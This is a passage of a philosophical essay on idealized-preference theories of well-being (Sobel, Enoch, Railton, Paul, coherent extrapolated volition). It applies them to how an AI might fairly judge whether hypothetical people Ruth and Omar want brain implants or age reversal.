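Sobel replies that Enoch missed the best reason for idealizing. A person who wants something because of a false picture of it wants, in one sense, "the option as it is falsely imagined to be" rather than the real option. Giving her accurate information ensures that her desire is for the real option. The procedure then tracks an independent fact, as Enoch demands, but that fact concerns only what the option would be like. Her desires still determine whether the option is good for her.

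He illustrates this with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. These steps all help her taste the ice cream as it is. The testers could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody, including its designer, knew what the result would be. They can justify every step without referring to any particular flavour.

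A designer can follow their example by writing down her reason for each condition before anyone estimates how it would change the number of refusals. If the reason is that the condition gives people a more accurate picture of their options, Sobel's defence covers it. If her only reason is that the condition makes the results look better, Enoch's accusation is fair.

Sobel has another argument against the charge of rigging, but it is weaker in this dispute. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want, and he observes that someone who wished to fix the answers would hardly choose a method whose results are so hard to know. But a designer who suspects that more powerful minds tend to favour enhancement can make that outcome more likely without being able to predict Ruth's verdict.

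The two philosophers also disagree about whether idealized desires belong to the person. Enoch thinks the subjectivist's concern is with people as they are. Sobel answers that nobody feels threatened when a parent says "try it, you might like it", or when locals recommend a restaurant, and that people are "typically" not alienated from the desires they would have with better information. He is surely right about restaurants, and probably about Ruth's estimate of the risk, since she would hardly feel alienated from a corrected figure. But his claim may not cover her objection to letting an extrapolated self decide for her, which is less typical.

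In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his rejoinder to Sobel, Enoch again notes that philosophers who explain value by our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. In a footnote to the original paper, he had already raised this point against Donald Hubin and Robert Noggle, neither of whom idealizes. Hubin counts only what people want for its own sake, and Noggle gives priority to desires that a person identifies with. Enoch asked why some desires should count and others not, and said they owed an answer just as idealizers do. Likewise, a designer who gives up idealization and promises to act only on people's "deeper" desires has to explain why Ruth's horror of surgery is shallow and Omar's hope of a sharper mind is deep.

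Sobel's defence also works better for some desires than for others. Jay Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, distinguishes liking something (being disposed to enjoy it) from being committed to bringing it about. He describes a pregnant woman who commits to full-time motherhood "for better or worse". She has a false idea of what it will be like and will not enjoy it, but she does not care, because the commitment expresses her love. Jian argues that a forecast of her enjoyment cannot completely cancel such a commitment.

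Ruth's belief in a natural arc is closer to this woman's commitment than to a taste in ice cream. An accurate forecast that she would enjoy life at 130 does not refute it, because she never claimed she would be miserable. Likewise, a forecast that Omar will be bored at 150 would not refute his belief that growth has no proper limit. A designer who uses forecasts of enjoyment to overturn one of these beliefs must let them overturn the other, and she would do better to use them against neither.

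Even a forecast that bears on a desire may not justify ignoring it. Stéphane Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, describes a young man who is passionate about becoming a philosopher but has little idea of what the career involves. If he could consider the career properly, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist instead. He can't do so now, and he gets upset when anyone tries to explain it. On Sobel's view, political activism is good for this man and philosophy is not. Lemaire objects that the man does not currently care about activism, and that disregarding his enthusiasm for philosophy is unacceptably paternalistic.

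Dale Dorsey thinks critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked that it can play very different roles in a theory. In his own theory, as Lemaire explains it, idealization helps to establish what the actual person values. It cannot make something good for her that she does not value now. So the young man's future interest in activism gives nobody a reason to push him towards it today. But Dorsey also denies that philosophy is good for the young man, so Lemaire thinks Dorsey too disregards the young man's enthusiasm. Ruth would have the same complaint if an AI discounted her refusal because a better-informed Ruth would not refuse. That complaint is weaker if she is willing to hear the true figure, which is one reason for an AI to offer people corrections before acting on those corrections.

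### Six ordinary conditions

Accurate information is one of several improvements a designer might reasonably consider. The table lists six, and all of them pass Sobel's test if the designer words them plainly. They differ in how many of Ruth's and Omar's grounds they can affect.

| Idealizing condition | Ruth's grounds that it can affect | Omar's grounds that it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| True factual beliefs | Her estimate of the risk | His estimate of the benefit |
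| Consistency | Her belief in a natural arc, if it clashes with her other views | His belief in limitless growth, if it clashes with his other views |
| More time | All three | All three |
| Calm | Her estimate of the risk, if fear inflates it | His estimate of the benefit, if hope or fear inflates it |
| Freedom from pressure | None, unless someone is pressing her to refuse | None, unless someone is pressing him to accept |
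| Being more the person one wished to be | Her belief in a natural arc and her objection to being spoken for | His belief in limitless growth and his objection to being overruled |

### True beliefs

This condition has the strongest justification, but a designer can make it too demanding. Luke Elson, in a review of Sobel's *From Valuing to Value*, points out that correcting someone's false beliefs is much less than giving her all the true ones. If an apparent reason disappears once a person learns one important fact, such as what is in her glass, it probably was not a real reason. If it would disappear only once she knew everything potentially relevant, the case against it is much weaker. One correction changes Ruth's estimate of the risk. If nothing short of total knowledge would change her belief in a natural arc, the AI has little basis for calling that belief a mistake. The narrower condition,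 that a person has no false beliefs about the facts she relies on, is also less likely to require a mind that no human has.

Even the narrower condition can let value judgments into the list of facts. People who agree on all the biology can still disagree about whether ageing is a disease, although it looks like a factual question that Ruth could get wrong. "Serious harm" is no more neutral. A surgeon may count strokes and infections, while Ruth also counts a change in her sense of humour. A designer who adopts the surgeon's definition will report that one patient in a hundred suffers serious harm, and will think she has corrected a factual error when she has partly overruled Ruth's values.

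How a desire is described also affects what mistakes the AI will find to correct. Jian discusses someone who is about to pick up a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, when a glass of real gin is nearby. If she wants this very glass of gin, her desire cannot be satisfied. If she wants a glass of gin within reach, she can still have one. If she just wants some gin, her desire involves no mistake.

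The same applies to Ruth's refusal. An AI might record that she wants to avoid an operation that seriously harms one patient in ten. The operation on offer doesn't carry that risk, so correcting the figure seems to remove her refusal entirely. If the AI instead records that she wants no operation on her brain, her refusal stands whatever the figure is. Omar might want an implant that greatly helps one patient in two, or he might want any chance of a sharper mind. The AI should ask Ruth and Omar which they mean. If it cannot ask, it should describe what each of them wants in equally broad terms.

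Jian argues that rejecting misinformed desires is not entirely procedural. His example is the European explorers who searched for the golden kingdom of El Dorado. They knew what finding it would be like, and they would have loved it, but their desire was defective because there was no such place. He concludes that anyone who wants to reject such desires must accept a rule against unachievable aims. He calls this rule "semi-substantive" because it excludes a class of aims without requiring any particular one.

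A designer could use such a rule against either side. If the AI understands Omar as wanting to grow forever, it may dismiss his desire as impossible, but if it understands him as preferring more growth to less, he can have what he wants at every stage. An unsympathetic designer could also dismiss Ruth's hope for a natural life by arguing that nobody who has had vaccines and antibiotics is living one.

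### Consistency

Lemaire reports that Dorsey requires a person's attitudes to be at least minimally coherent, because it can be unclear what someone values when their attitudes conflict. This condition excludes very little, and Ruth could meet it, because odd or terrible aims can be fully consistent. Sobel discusses several imaginary people with such aims, including John Rawls's man who wants to count blades of grass and Allan Gibbard's anorexic, who would rather die than be plump enough to survive.

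The case of the anorexic gives a designer a good reason to add a substantive condition, such as that an idealized person wants to go on living. That condition would save someone whom most people think an AI should save. But it would also count against Ruth, who declines several extra decades of life, so the designer would have unintentionally decided the dispute over age reversal. It is safer to ask whether an illness is distorting the person's thinking.

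Requiring consistency becomes more intrusive when the AI finds a conflict and has to resolve it. Suppose Ruth believes in a natural arc but takes pills for her blood pressure. She could drop the belief, stop taking the pills, or explain that the pills prevent illness while age reversal does away with old age. Omar may believe in limitless growth but also want to remain the man his wife married, and he too could resolve the conflict in several ways. Consistency alone does not show which resolution is right, so the designer needs a further rule, and even one that looks neutral can decide the outcome. "Keep whichever set of desires allows the most of them to be satisfied" would favour Omar nearly every time, because a longer life has room for more satisfied desires.

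Yudkowsky considers a Fred who refuses to think about box B. He calls this Fred's volition muddled and goes no further, which sets a sensible precedent. If there are several ways to make someone's views consistent and nothing she believes favours one of them, the AI should not choose for her.

### Time, calm and freedom from pressure

Extra time to think can bias the result if the designer chooses when the thinking stops. This is easy to miss because more time seems the most harmless condition, as Yudkowsky's example of the banana suggests. Given a year, Ruth might refuse in January, accept in March and refuse again by June. A designer who lets refusers keep thinking until they accept, then stops them, will get many acceptances. She could get refusals the same way by sending only Omar back to think again. The designer needs to fix the length in advance and limit it to weeks or months that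 the real person could have, because decades of extra thought would bring back a lifespan that Ruth does not want.

The condition of calm is harder to word fairly. Treating fear of change as a distortion and fear of death as good sense would be biased, because Ruth's extrapolated self would lose her fear of the operation while Omar's would keep the fear that makes age reversal so attractive to him. Removing both fears would be more even-handed, but it would also remove part of what makes a forecast accurate. Sobel takes his idea of an accurate forecast from Henry Sidgwick, who wanted it to be "emotional as well as intellectual". If Ruth felt nothing at the thought of outliving her world, she would have a less accurate picture of her options than she actually does.

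Calm is better defined by how an emotion affects her thinking, whatever the emotion is about. Panic that stops her taking in the complication rate is a distortion, but dread that remains after she has understood the rate is part of her response to the option. The designer should apply the same rule to Omar's excitement, which can also stop him taking in a figure. Calling attachment to one's present condition a failure of calm would hide the separate question of whether that attachment is an error.

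A designer who requires freedom from pressure must decide which influences count as pressure, and she will be tempted to notice only the pressure that seems strange to her. If she counts a religious upbringing, she can discount many of the refusals that highly religious Americans gave in Pew's survey, and if she counts fear of losing one's job to an enhanced colleague, she can discount many acceptances.

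She also cannot remove every social influence, since that would leave the person in the padded cell that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. A workable rule might define pressure as any threat or penalty that other people attach to one of the choices. Under this rule, a congregation that would shun Ruth for accepting is applying pressure, and so is an employer who would dismiss Omar for refusing. An honest sermon or advertisement is not pressure. The rule does not discount Ruth's belief in a natural arc, even if she first heard of it in church, since most people, including Omar, got their beliefs from someone else.

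### Being more the person one wished to be

This condition takes its content from the person's own ideals, so it does not appear to exclude any option. But Sobel's defence of accurate forecasts does not support it, because a more patient or courageous Ruth does not necessarily have a better idea of what an implant is like. The condition also gives special weight to wishes about oneself, so it faces the question Enoch put to Noggle. The best answer is probably that people already use such wishes to criticise their own behaviour, as Fred would if he saw that hatred motivated his plan to kill Steve.

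Most ideals are vague enough to support either enhancement or refusal. If Ruth wishes she were braver, a designer who assumes she is afraid of surgery will conclude that a braver Ruth would have the implant. But Ruth may mean the courage to face old age without help. If Omar wishes he were more content with what he has, that could be a reason to decline age reversal, or he may only mean that he wants to stop envying his brother's house. A designer who includes "more open to new experience" in everyone's ideal self has made the condition substantive, which is worse than vagueness.

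Fred would recognise that his decision fell short of his own standard. An AI could require the same recognition from Ruth, and let her ideals overturn her refusal only if she accepts that refusing would be a failure of courage. It should also consider that making her own decisions may be one of her ideals, in which case becoming more the person she wished to be could lead her to object even more firmly to an extrapolated self.

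### A working standard from medical law

Courts and hospitals have long had to decide when to respect a refusal that seems foolish. In England and Wales they apply the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Section 3 lists four things a person must be able to do to make a decision for herself: understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it in reaching the decision, and communicate the result. Doctors may not conclude that she cannot understand the information until they have tried explaining it in a way that suits her, for instance with simple language or pictures. The standard for communication is also low enough that, according to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, someone who can only blink to indicate yes or no can meet it.

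This list does not directly exclude any decision, so it passes Sobel's test. Parliament also added two protections that an extrapolation procedure could copy. Assessors must assume that a person has capacity until somebody establishes that she lacks it, and they may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise.

The guide *Case law and the process of assessing mental capacity* quotes a further requirement, that the inability must come from an impairment or disturbance "in the functioning of, the mind or brain". This makes it harder to treat an unpopular opinion as a form of incapacity. A designer who borrowed the requirement would have to judge impairment against ordinary human functioning. Otherwise a supporter of enhancement could argue that every brain without an implant is impaired, and Ruth would lose her right to refuse an implant because she had not already accepted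 one.

"Use or weigh" is the part of the test most open to abuse, because someone who cannot weigh a fact may look like someone who thinks it unimportant. The Court of Protection faced this problem in 2015, in King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C. C had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and was refusing the dialysis that would probably have saved her life. She dreaded growing old and believed she had lost her "sparkle". Two psychiatrists thought she was unable to use or weigh the information about her likely recovery. The objection was that C had weighed the information and reached a conclusion that others found appalling.

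Mr Justice MacDonald decided that C had capacity. He reasoned that applying her own values to information does not make a person unable to weigh it, even if those values lead her to give it no weight. He accepted that C's reasons might alarm or horrify many people. C dreaded old age, whereas Ruth regards it as part of a good life, and age reversal might have removed one of C's reasons for refusing. But the judge did not have to decide whether youth and glamour are worth dying for, so his reasoning would protect Ruth's refusal and Omar's acceptance equally well.

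It also suggests that an AI should look for signs that Ruth cannot weigh the prospect of sharper reasoning, such as being unable to repeat what the AI told her, or continuing to cite the old complication rate a minute after agreeing that it was wrong. Giving the prospect no weight is not evidence of this by itself. The AI should look for the same signs in Omar. An assessor who approves of a decision has little reason to question the capacity of the person who made it, so a procedure that tests capacity only when an answer seems surprising will mostly test people its designer disagrees with.

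The legal test sets a much lower standard than idealization. Doctors ask whether a patient can think well enough to make the decision, while coherent extrapolated volition is what she would decide if she could think far better. Ruth and Omar would both meet the legal standard once the AI had explained the true figures, and both decisions would stand. The hunter-gatherer Fred would not meet it if asked to choose the code for a safe AI, because no picture or simple sentence would make the question clear to him. Ruth can certainly understand a complication rate, but it is less certain that anyone without an implant can understand what it would be like to live with one.

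## Avoiding a judge who has already been enhanced

A designer could respond to that doubt by making the extrapolated Ruth intelligent enough to work out what life with an implant is like, or by giving her first-hand experience of life both with and without one. Neither condition directly rules out any option, so both pass Sobel's test. But a Ruth who meets either condition may already have gone through much of the change that the actual Ruth refuses.

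Philosophers call this kind of judge an ideal advisor. The advisor is an improved version of a person and says what the actual person should want or do in her actual situation.

### Why a cleverer advisor need not recommend cleverness

The best-known version is in Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the result A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

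Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated and doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, even knowing how unpleasant he will find them.

Railton asks what A+ wants for A rather than for himself, because their needs differ. A+ already has all the information, so he wants no more, but he may well want A to find out more. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, 2013; CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition) gives an everyday example. Someone who wants to go to the cinema should look up the session times, although a fully informed version of her would have no reason to.

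The same reasoning applies to abilities. Ruth-Plus may need her extra intelligence to give good advice, but it doesn't follow that Ruth needs it to live well. A surgeon can advise her sister not to study medicine. Ruth-Plus might likewise see that Ruth's friendships and work suit the mind Ruth already has, and advise her not to change it.

A designer who admires intelligence may find this hard to believe. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that people overwhelmingly associate intelligence with good traits, and so expect intelligent people to have other virtues. They warn against assuming the same about machines, whose intelligence they define as skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. By that definition, more intelligence would make Ruth better at living a life with a natural arc and Omar better at prolonging his. Human minds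 probably don't separate skill from goals so neatly. Extra neurons could change what Ruth enjoys and whom she finds interesting, and nobody knows in which direction.

Railton acknowledges a version of this problem. A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A again, in which case idealizing a person changes what it is supposed to measure. Railton doesn't think this justifies scepticism, because asking people about their ordinary preferences can change those too. His answer is fair for Lonnie, since learning about dehydration is unlikely to change how he feels about milk in general. It is less reassuring for Ruth, because the change that turns her into Ruth-Plus is the one she wants advice about.

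Railton also claims that facts about Lonnie make the clear fluids good for him, and that the wishes of Lonnie-Plus only reflect those facts. This gives the designer a partial check. If Ruth-Plus recommends the implant, the AI should be able to name the facts about Ruth that support the recommendation. It might report that Ruth wants to keep playing chess with her grandson and will lose the ability within five years without the implant. If it can report only that Ruth-Plus finds ordinary thinking tedious, it has learned about the advisor but not about what is good for Ruth.

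### What the advisor should want for someone else

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton leaves out the standard the advisor should use. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this desire reflects his own goals, not the neighbour's good. Similarly, an advisor who wants leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self hasn't shown that hard work is good for anyone. The natural fix, requiring her to be benevolent, would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for the other person, which is what the theory is supposed to define.

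Zhuang (2025) similarly argues that Railton's account either is circular or has trouble explaining why anyone should care about the advisor's wishes. Connie Rosati, who has criticized the theory since the 1990s, also requires that a person's good be able to motivate that person.

Shemmer proposes a more modest requirement than benevolence. The advisor should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. Shemmer illustrates this with an advisor who converts to a religion. The advisor's information permitted the conversion but did not require it, and he now wants his actual self to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual person to follow this advice.

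This requirement suits the dispute over enhancement. Suppose Ruth-Plus comes to believe in limitless growth, but nothing she has learned requires that belief. Then her change of mind is like the conversion, and Ruth has no reason to copy it. If Omar-Plus comes round to natural arcs in the same way, Omar can ignore him. The AI may pass on the advisors' discoveries but not their mere changes in preference.

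### Can one judge know both lives?

Sobel's defence of idealization requires an advisor who is more than clever and well informed, because an accurate forecast includes what an option would feel like. Sobel had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that no single judge could have such knowledge of every life open to a person. For example, someone could have her first kiss with any of many people, but after experiencing several of these possible first kisses, she can no longer experience the next as a person who has never kissed anyone. Sobel still regards such criticisms as serious, and concedes that an idealization loses its best justification to the extent that it cannot supply an accurate forecast.

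Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a review, Norlin (1995) explains her argument with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike a choice between peach and liquorice ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged, this choice determines which sensibilities she develops and which she stifles. For most people, fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, a judge would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

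Ruth's case fits this pattern closely. She values a natural arc partly for how a summer feels to someone who expects perhaps ten more. A judge who expects a thousand can know that Ruth feels this, but may not be able to feel it herself. A judge with Ruth's present mind may likewise be unable to feel the pleasures of an enhanced one. If the designer requires a judge who fully appreciates both lives, it may be that nobody could qualify.

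Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a judge leads to vexing problems, not that the judge is impossible. He also notes that her objection applies only to theories that require the judge to know everything about the options. It would not apply to a theory that required the judge to know only everything the person herself is capable of knowing.

Some comparisons are also easy without living either life. In the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, a reader imagines Alice, who spends a day with a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Alice clearly has the better day. Another reader answers that being able to judge one easy pair does not prove that we can judge every pair. Ruth's choice is much harder, because the two lives may differ more in what the person living them cares about than in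 how pleasant they are.

### Living the lives one after another

If a judge cannot hold two lives in mind at once, she might live them one after the other, but the order could affect her verdict. If Ruth lived the ordinary life first, she might find the enhanced one a relief from forgetting names. If she lived the enhanced life first, she might spend the ordinary one noticing what she could no longer do, or be grateful that it was less demanding. Railton hoped to build up A+'s knowledge through a series of small corrections, each with a fairly definite effect on what A wants, but he acknowledged that this works only if their order makes no difference in the end, which he called "a big 'if'".

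Sobel considers a repair in which the judge undergoes an amnesia procedure after each life, so that she lives the next with no memory of those before it. After the last life, she regains her memories and compares them all. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, Sobel finds two faults with this. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, so the judge may still be unable to assess it properly. The process might also drive her insane. The designer could require her to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Ruth to speak for her would go mad, leaving no suitable judge.

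Gwern mainly criticizes Sobel for expecting a judge who never makes a mistake. He argues that no moral system could meet that standard, so an argument that relies on it would rule out all of them. He also thinks the worry about insanity treats an idealized judge as if it had ordinary human weaknesses. Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that an AI using extrapolated volition can tolerate some errors because it only has to find out roughly what people value, whereas philosophers who use ideal advisors to define value need a right answer in every case.

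This reply is convincing about random errors, but it does not cover errors that mostly favour one side, which the amnesia procedure may well produce when one of the lives is enhanced. If the final judge has an ordinary brain, she may remember the enhanced life only vaguely, as conversations she can no longer follow, which is unfair to Omar. If she has an enhanced brain, she can recall both lives, but she looks back on the ordinary one with the kind of mind that Ruth declined. Forgetting between lives removes the effect of their order, but the designer must still choose which kind of brain the final judge has.

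### Looking back on an ordinary life

In the second case, according to Sobel's last objection in the 1994 paper, the advisor could grow so used to her improved condition that she might think her actual self would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare her to a person who has suffered severe mental damage in an accident. Such a person may be unable to judge her present life because she keeps comparing it with the one she lost. The advisor might similarly have a low opinion of Ruth's life because it is so much worse than her own, even though Ruth's life is good.

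Yudkowsky suggested a remedy in the comments on their article. He thinks the reaction may come from the way people weigh changes, since they typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An idealized judge would need consistent preferences in any case, so he would have it evaluate outcomes rather than gains and losses, and then give it an accurate model of the original person. The judge would no longer see her present condition as a terrible fall, and would correctly predict how she would feel about any improvement.

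This would help with an advisor who is upset by the contrast, but not with one who calmly values complex thought above everything Ruth has. Another reader defended extrapolation by arguing that an advisor with such a low opinion of ordinary life would have no reason to recommend death. The obvious advice would be to "uplift the ordinary human to its own level", since creating the advisor had already required that ability. This is a sensible answer to the fear of being killed, but it would alarm Ruth, because the reader assumes that someone who looks down on her condition should recommend ending that condition.

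A judge who has been enhanced can also be biased against enhancement. If she returned to an ordinary life, she might adjust within months and wonder why enhancement had seemed so important. People also get used to good things and stop noticing them, so an enhanced advisor might undervalue an implant she had worn for forty years. The designer should therefore examine how each judge arrived at her viewpoint, whichever answer she gives.

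### Transformative experience

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why people face a small version of this problem even without an advisor. She describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent may do both. In Paul's best-known example, so would becoming a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but no human can know what it is like.

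The usual advice to someone making a decision is to estimate how good each outcome would be for her and choose accordingly. Paul argues that this fails for a transformative choice, because a person cannot estimate the value of an experience she is unable to imagine. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that she might instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. That suits Omar, who is curious about both. Ruth can answer that she does not want to find out, which on Paul's account would be a reasonable ground for refusing.

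Paul applies her argument to cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals and send them to the hearing nerve. An adult who has been deaf from birth cannot know beforehand what hearing through an implant would be like for her. Hearing parents who choose an implant for a deaf baby have never lived as deaf people, so they do not know what that life is like.

The case is useful because people disagree about whether the implant is an improvement. Many Deaf people (the capital letter shows that they belong to a signing community) regard deafness as part of a language and a culture. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf, an American advocacy organisation, deplored the US regulator's approval of implants for children, though it took a more accepting position in 2000. Many people with implants and many signers without them are glad to be as they are.

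Asking only deaf adults who chose an implant, or only those who declined one, would decide the answer in advance. Asking both groups is much fairer, but it still doesn't show which life would be better for someone who could have either. Adults who choose an implant are likely to be those who expect to enjoy hearing, and those who decline are likely to have friends and work in a signing community, so each group may be right about its own life. People who lost their hearing as adults are a poor guide to Ruth's case because they remember sound and want it back, while she has never had the reasoning she is declining.

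Matthew Adler describes a further limit in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*. If a person's welfare depends on traits that an observer could not acquire without becoming someone else, the observer cannot fully put herself in that person's place. Someone who has signed all her life and someone who has always heard may be unable to put themselves fully in each other's place, and the same may be true of Ruth and Ruth-Plus.

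Having lived a life does not automatically make someone the right judge of it either. Yudkowsky observes in the same comments that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and that he does not want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He would prefer it to work out how his current values judge his possible future experiences, including the experience of satisfying new desires. An implant might be nothing like heroin, but if users love it, a designer still needs some way to tell whether it has given them something good or has mainly made them want to keep it, and their enthusiasm doesn't help. The same doubt applies to Ruth's contentment with an ordinary life.

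### How the arithmetic can decide

A designer who accepts all this might combine a person's viewpoints from before and after enhancement. Suppose Nadia is undecided about an implant, and the AI can predict how she would rate the ordinary life and the enhanced life out of 100. Before having the implant, she would rate the ordinary life slightly higher, but afterwards she would rate the enhanced life much higher.

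| Nadia's viewpoint | Ordinary life | Enhanced life |
|---|---|---|
| Before enhancement | 70 | 60 |
| After enhancement | 30 | 85 |
| **Total** | **100** | **145** |
| Before, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Rescaled total** | **1** | **1** |

Adding the scores favours enhancement by 145 to 100. If each viewpoint's ratings are rescaled so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1, the result is a tie. Both calculations use the same predictions about Nadia, so whether she gets a recommendation depends on the method of comparison.

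Adding the scores is right only if a point means the same to both Nadias. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that this is the familiar difficulty of comparing different people's well-being, but within one person. The enhanced Nadia's gap of 55 points might mean that she cares far more about the difference, or only that she uses more of the scale. Rescaling avoids the question by giving both viewpoints equal weight, even if one Nadia cares much less than the other. With only two options, rescaling amounts to a vote, so two viewpoints that disagree always tie.

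Adding the scores favours the option preferred by the viewpoint with the larger gap between its two scores, which is not always enhancement. If Nadia dreaded the implant beforehand (90 for the ordinary life, 10 for the enhanced) but was almost indifferent afterwards (60 and 65), adding would favour refusal by 150 to 75. If the gap of 55 in the original example is partly the exaggerated feeling of loss that Yudkowsky describes, the designer could divide both gaps in that example by 2.5. The totals would then be 151 and 133, so enhancement would still win, but by 18 points instead of 45.

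Rescaling has its own weakness, since adding an option can change the result. Suppose the designer includes a life with a severe brain injury, which both Nadias rate 0. The ordinary life now scores 1 before enhancement and about 0.35 after, while the enhanced life scores about 0.86 and 1. Enhancement wins by roughly 1.86 to 1.35, although nobody was considering the injury. If the designer instead includes a more powerful implant that Nadia would rate 60 before enhancement and 100 after, the original implant loses to the ordinary life by about 0.79 to 1. A designer who chooses the options can therefore break the tie in either direction.

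Krister Bykvist suggests another rule in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would feel about it while leading a different life. In Nadia's case, this rule excludes the enhanced Nadia's low opinion of the ordinary life, which is the rating Sobel's objection makes most suspect. It also excludes the ordinary Nadia's doubts about enhancement. The implant is then favoured by 85 to 70 if the two scales match, but the two lives tie at 1 each if the designer rescales the ratings.

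Bykvist's rule is attractive because it ignores people's opinions of lives they know only from outside. But a drug that made people delighted with whatever they had would score very well under it. The rule also gives no weight to Ruth's belief that prolonging her life would spoil it, unless she would still feel this while living the longer life. The designer should fix the method before she sees any ratings, and check whether the other reasonable methods give the same answer. If the answers differ, as they do for Nadia, the designer has not found out what Nadia would want.

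### Building a more modest judge

The simplest alternative is to limit the judge's reasoning to what the question needs. Yudkowsky suggests a way to do this in his own comments, where he describes an AI that models how a person decides, replaces her beliefs about the world with its own more accurate ones, and runs the same decision process again. The AI does the difficult science, and the person's own way of weighing things produces the verdict. Ruth would get the correct complication rate without needing extra neurons.

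An unenhanced judge, however, will miss anything that only a stronger mind can appreciate. If Bostrom is right that some posthuman values are beyond our current appreciation, using such a judge will favour refusal, and Omar could fairly complain. The designer can reduce this problem by letting the AI explain the benefits in terms an ordinary person can follow. She cannot remove it, though, and she should not treat an unenhanced judge as neutral just because most people are unenhanced.

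She could instead consult several advisors with different histories. Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss a model inspired by Bostrom, in which the AI simulates versions of a person from various starting times and along different paths, then lets some of them form a parliament that votes and makes trades. No advisor has to live every life, so none needs amnesia. A person's viewpoint also changes over time, and her idealized selves may give conflicting advice, which Sobel calls the problem of too many voices. The parliament solves this by turning their advice into a single decision.

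The outcome then depends heavily on how members are chosen. Muehlhauser and crazy88 observe that if most possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Age reversal creates a subtler problem. If the AI selects one version of Ruth from every decade of each possible life, a life of 90 years supplies nine members and a life of 900 years supplies ninety. Members from the longer life would win most votes simply because that life was longer. Giving equal numbers of seats to enhanced and unenhanced histories would avoid this, though a designer who includes ten kinds of implant must still decide whether they count as ten histories or one.

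Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, doubts that anyone can combine such advisors without being arbitrary. He imagines Greenie, who cares strongly about the environment and could become a mild-mannered conservationist or a violent eco-terrorist. Both would develop from her current values, each would be appalled by the other, and there is no other viewpoint from which to rank them. Horne would let the actual person choose which ideal self to trust. A reader of Muehlhauser and crazy88's article asks why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when people do not accept one as the final way to settle disagreements with each other. A designer may find disagreement among the advisors the most useful result. If enhanced and unenhanced advisors all tell Ruth to refuse, their advice is much stronger than any one advisor's. If the enhanced advisors disagree with the unenhanced ones, she learns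 how much the verdict depends on the choice of judge.

Detailed simulation also raises a moral problem. An advisor realistic enough to know what sixty years of ageing feels like might be a conscious being who has gone through it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask what its creators would owe it, and Yudkowsky wants the models to stay abstract so that the AI does not create people by accident.

Testimony avoids the need for a simulated Ruth who has lived both lives. The actual Ruth, or an extrapolated Ruth with an ordinary mind, could hear from real people who have lived one or the other. She could question them and decide for herself whose circumstances resemble hers. This also suits Shemmer's requirement, because someone she has reason to trust might see a justification that she cannot. But she would get only a description of the enhanced life, and if Paul is right, she cannot learn from a description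 what living it would be like.

Testimony would probably favour refusal at first, because nobody would yet have lived with the implant for long. The early users would also be people like Omar, and Ruth might learn little about herself from their delight. With age reversal, testimony would later shift towards acceptance whichever life is better, because people who refused would die at around ninety while those who accepted would still be alive to recommend it. The AI would need to record what refusers said near the end of their lives and give it the same prominence as testimony from those who accepted. It should also look for people who had an implant removed or stopped reversing their age. They come closest to knowing both lives, although they lived them in a particular order and had some reason to go back.

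For Ruth and Omar, the best of these choices is a judge with ordinary reasoning, accurate facts and testimony from both sides. Neither of them then has to defer to a judge whose own nature already favors one side. Omar bears more of the risk, since some benefits of enhancement may be impossible to describe to him. But he already wants the implant, so a judge who understates its benefits harms him only if the AI treats the judge's silence about them as a reason to overturn his decision.

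## Setting the default and judging attachment to the status quo

A judge with an ordinary mind is likely to be attached to things as they are. If that attachment is a bias, an idealization procedure should presumably correct it, along with Ruth's mistaken estimate of the risk, but if it is something she cares about, correcting it would mean overruling her. The same question arises when the procedure gives no clear answer, because the designer then needs a default, and the most obvious one is to leave the person as she is.

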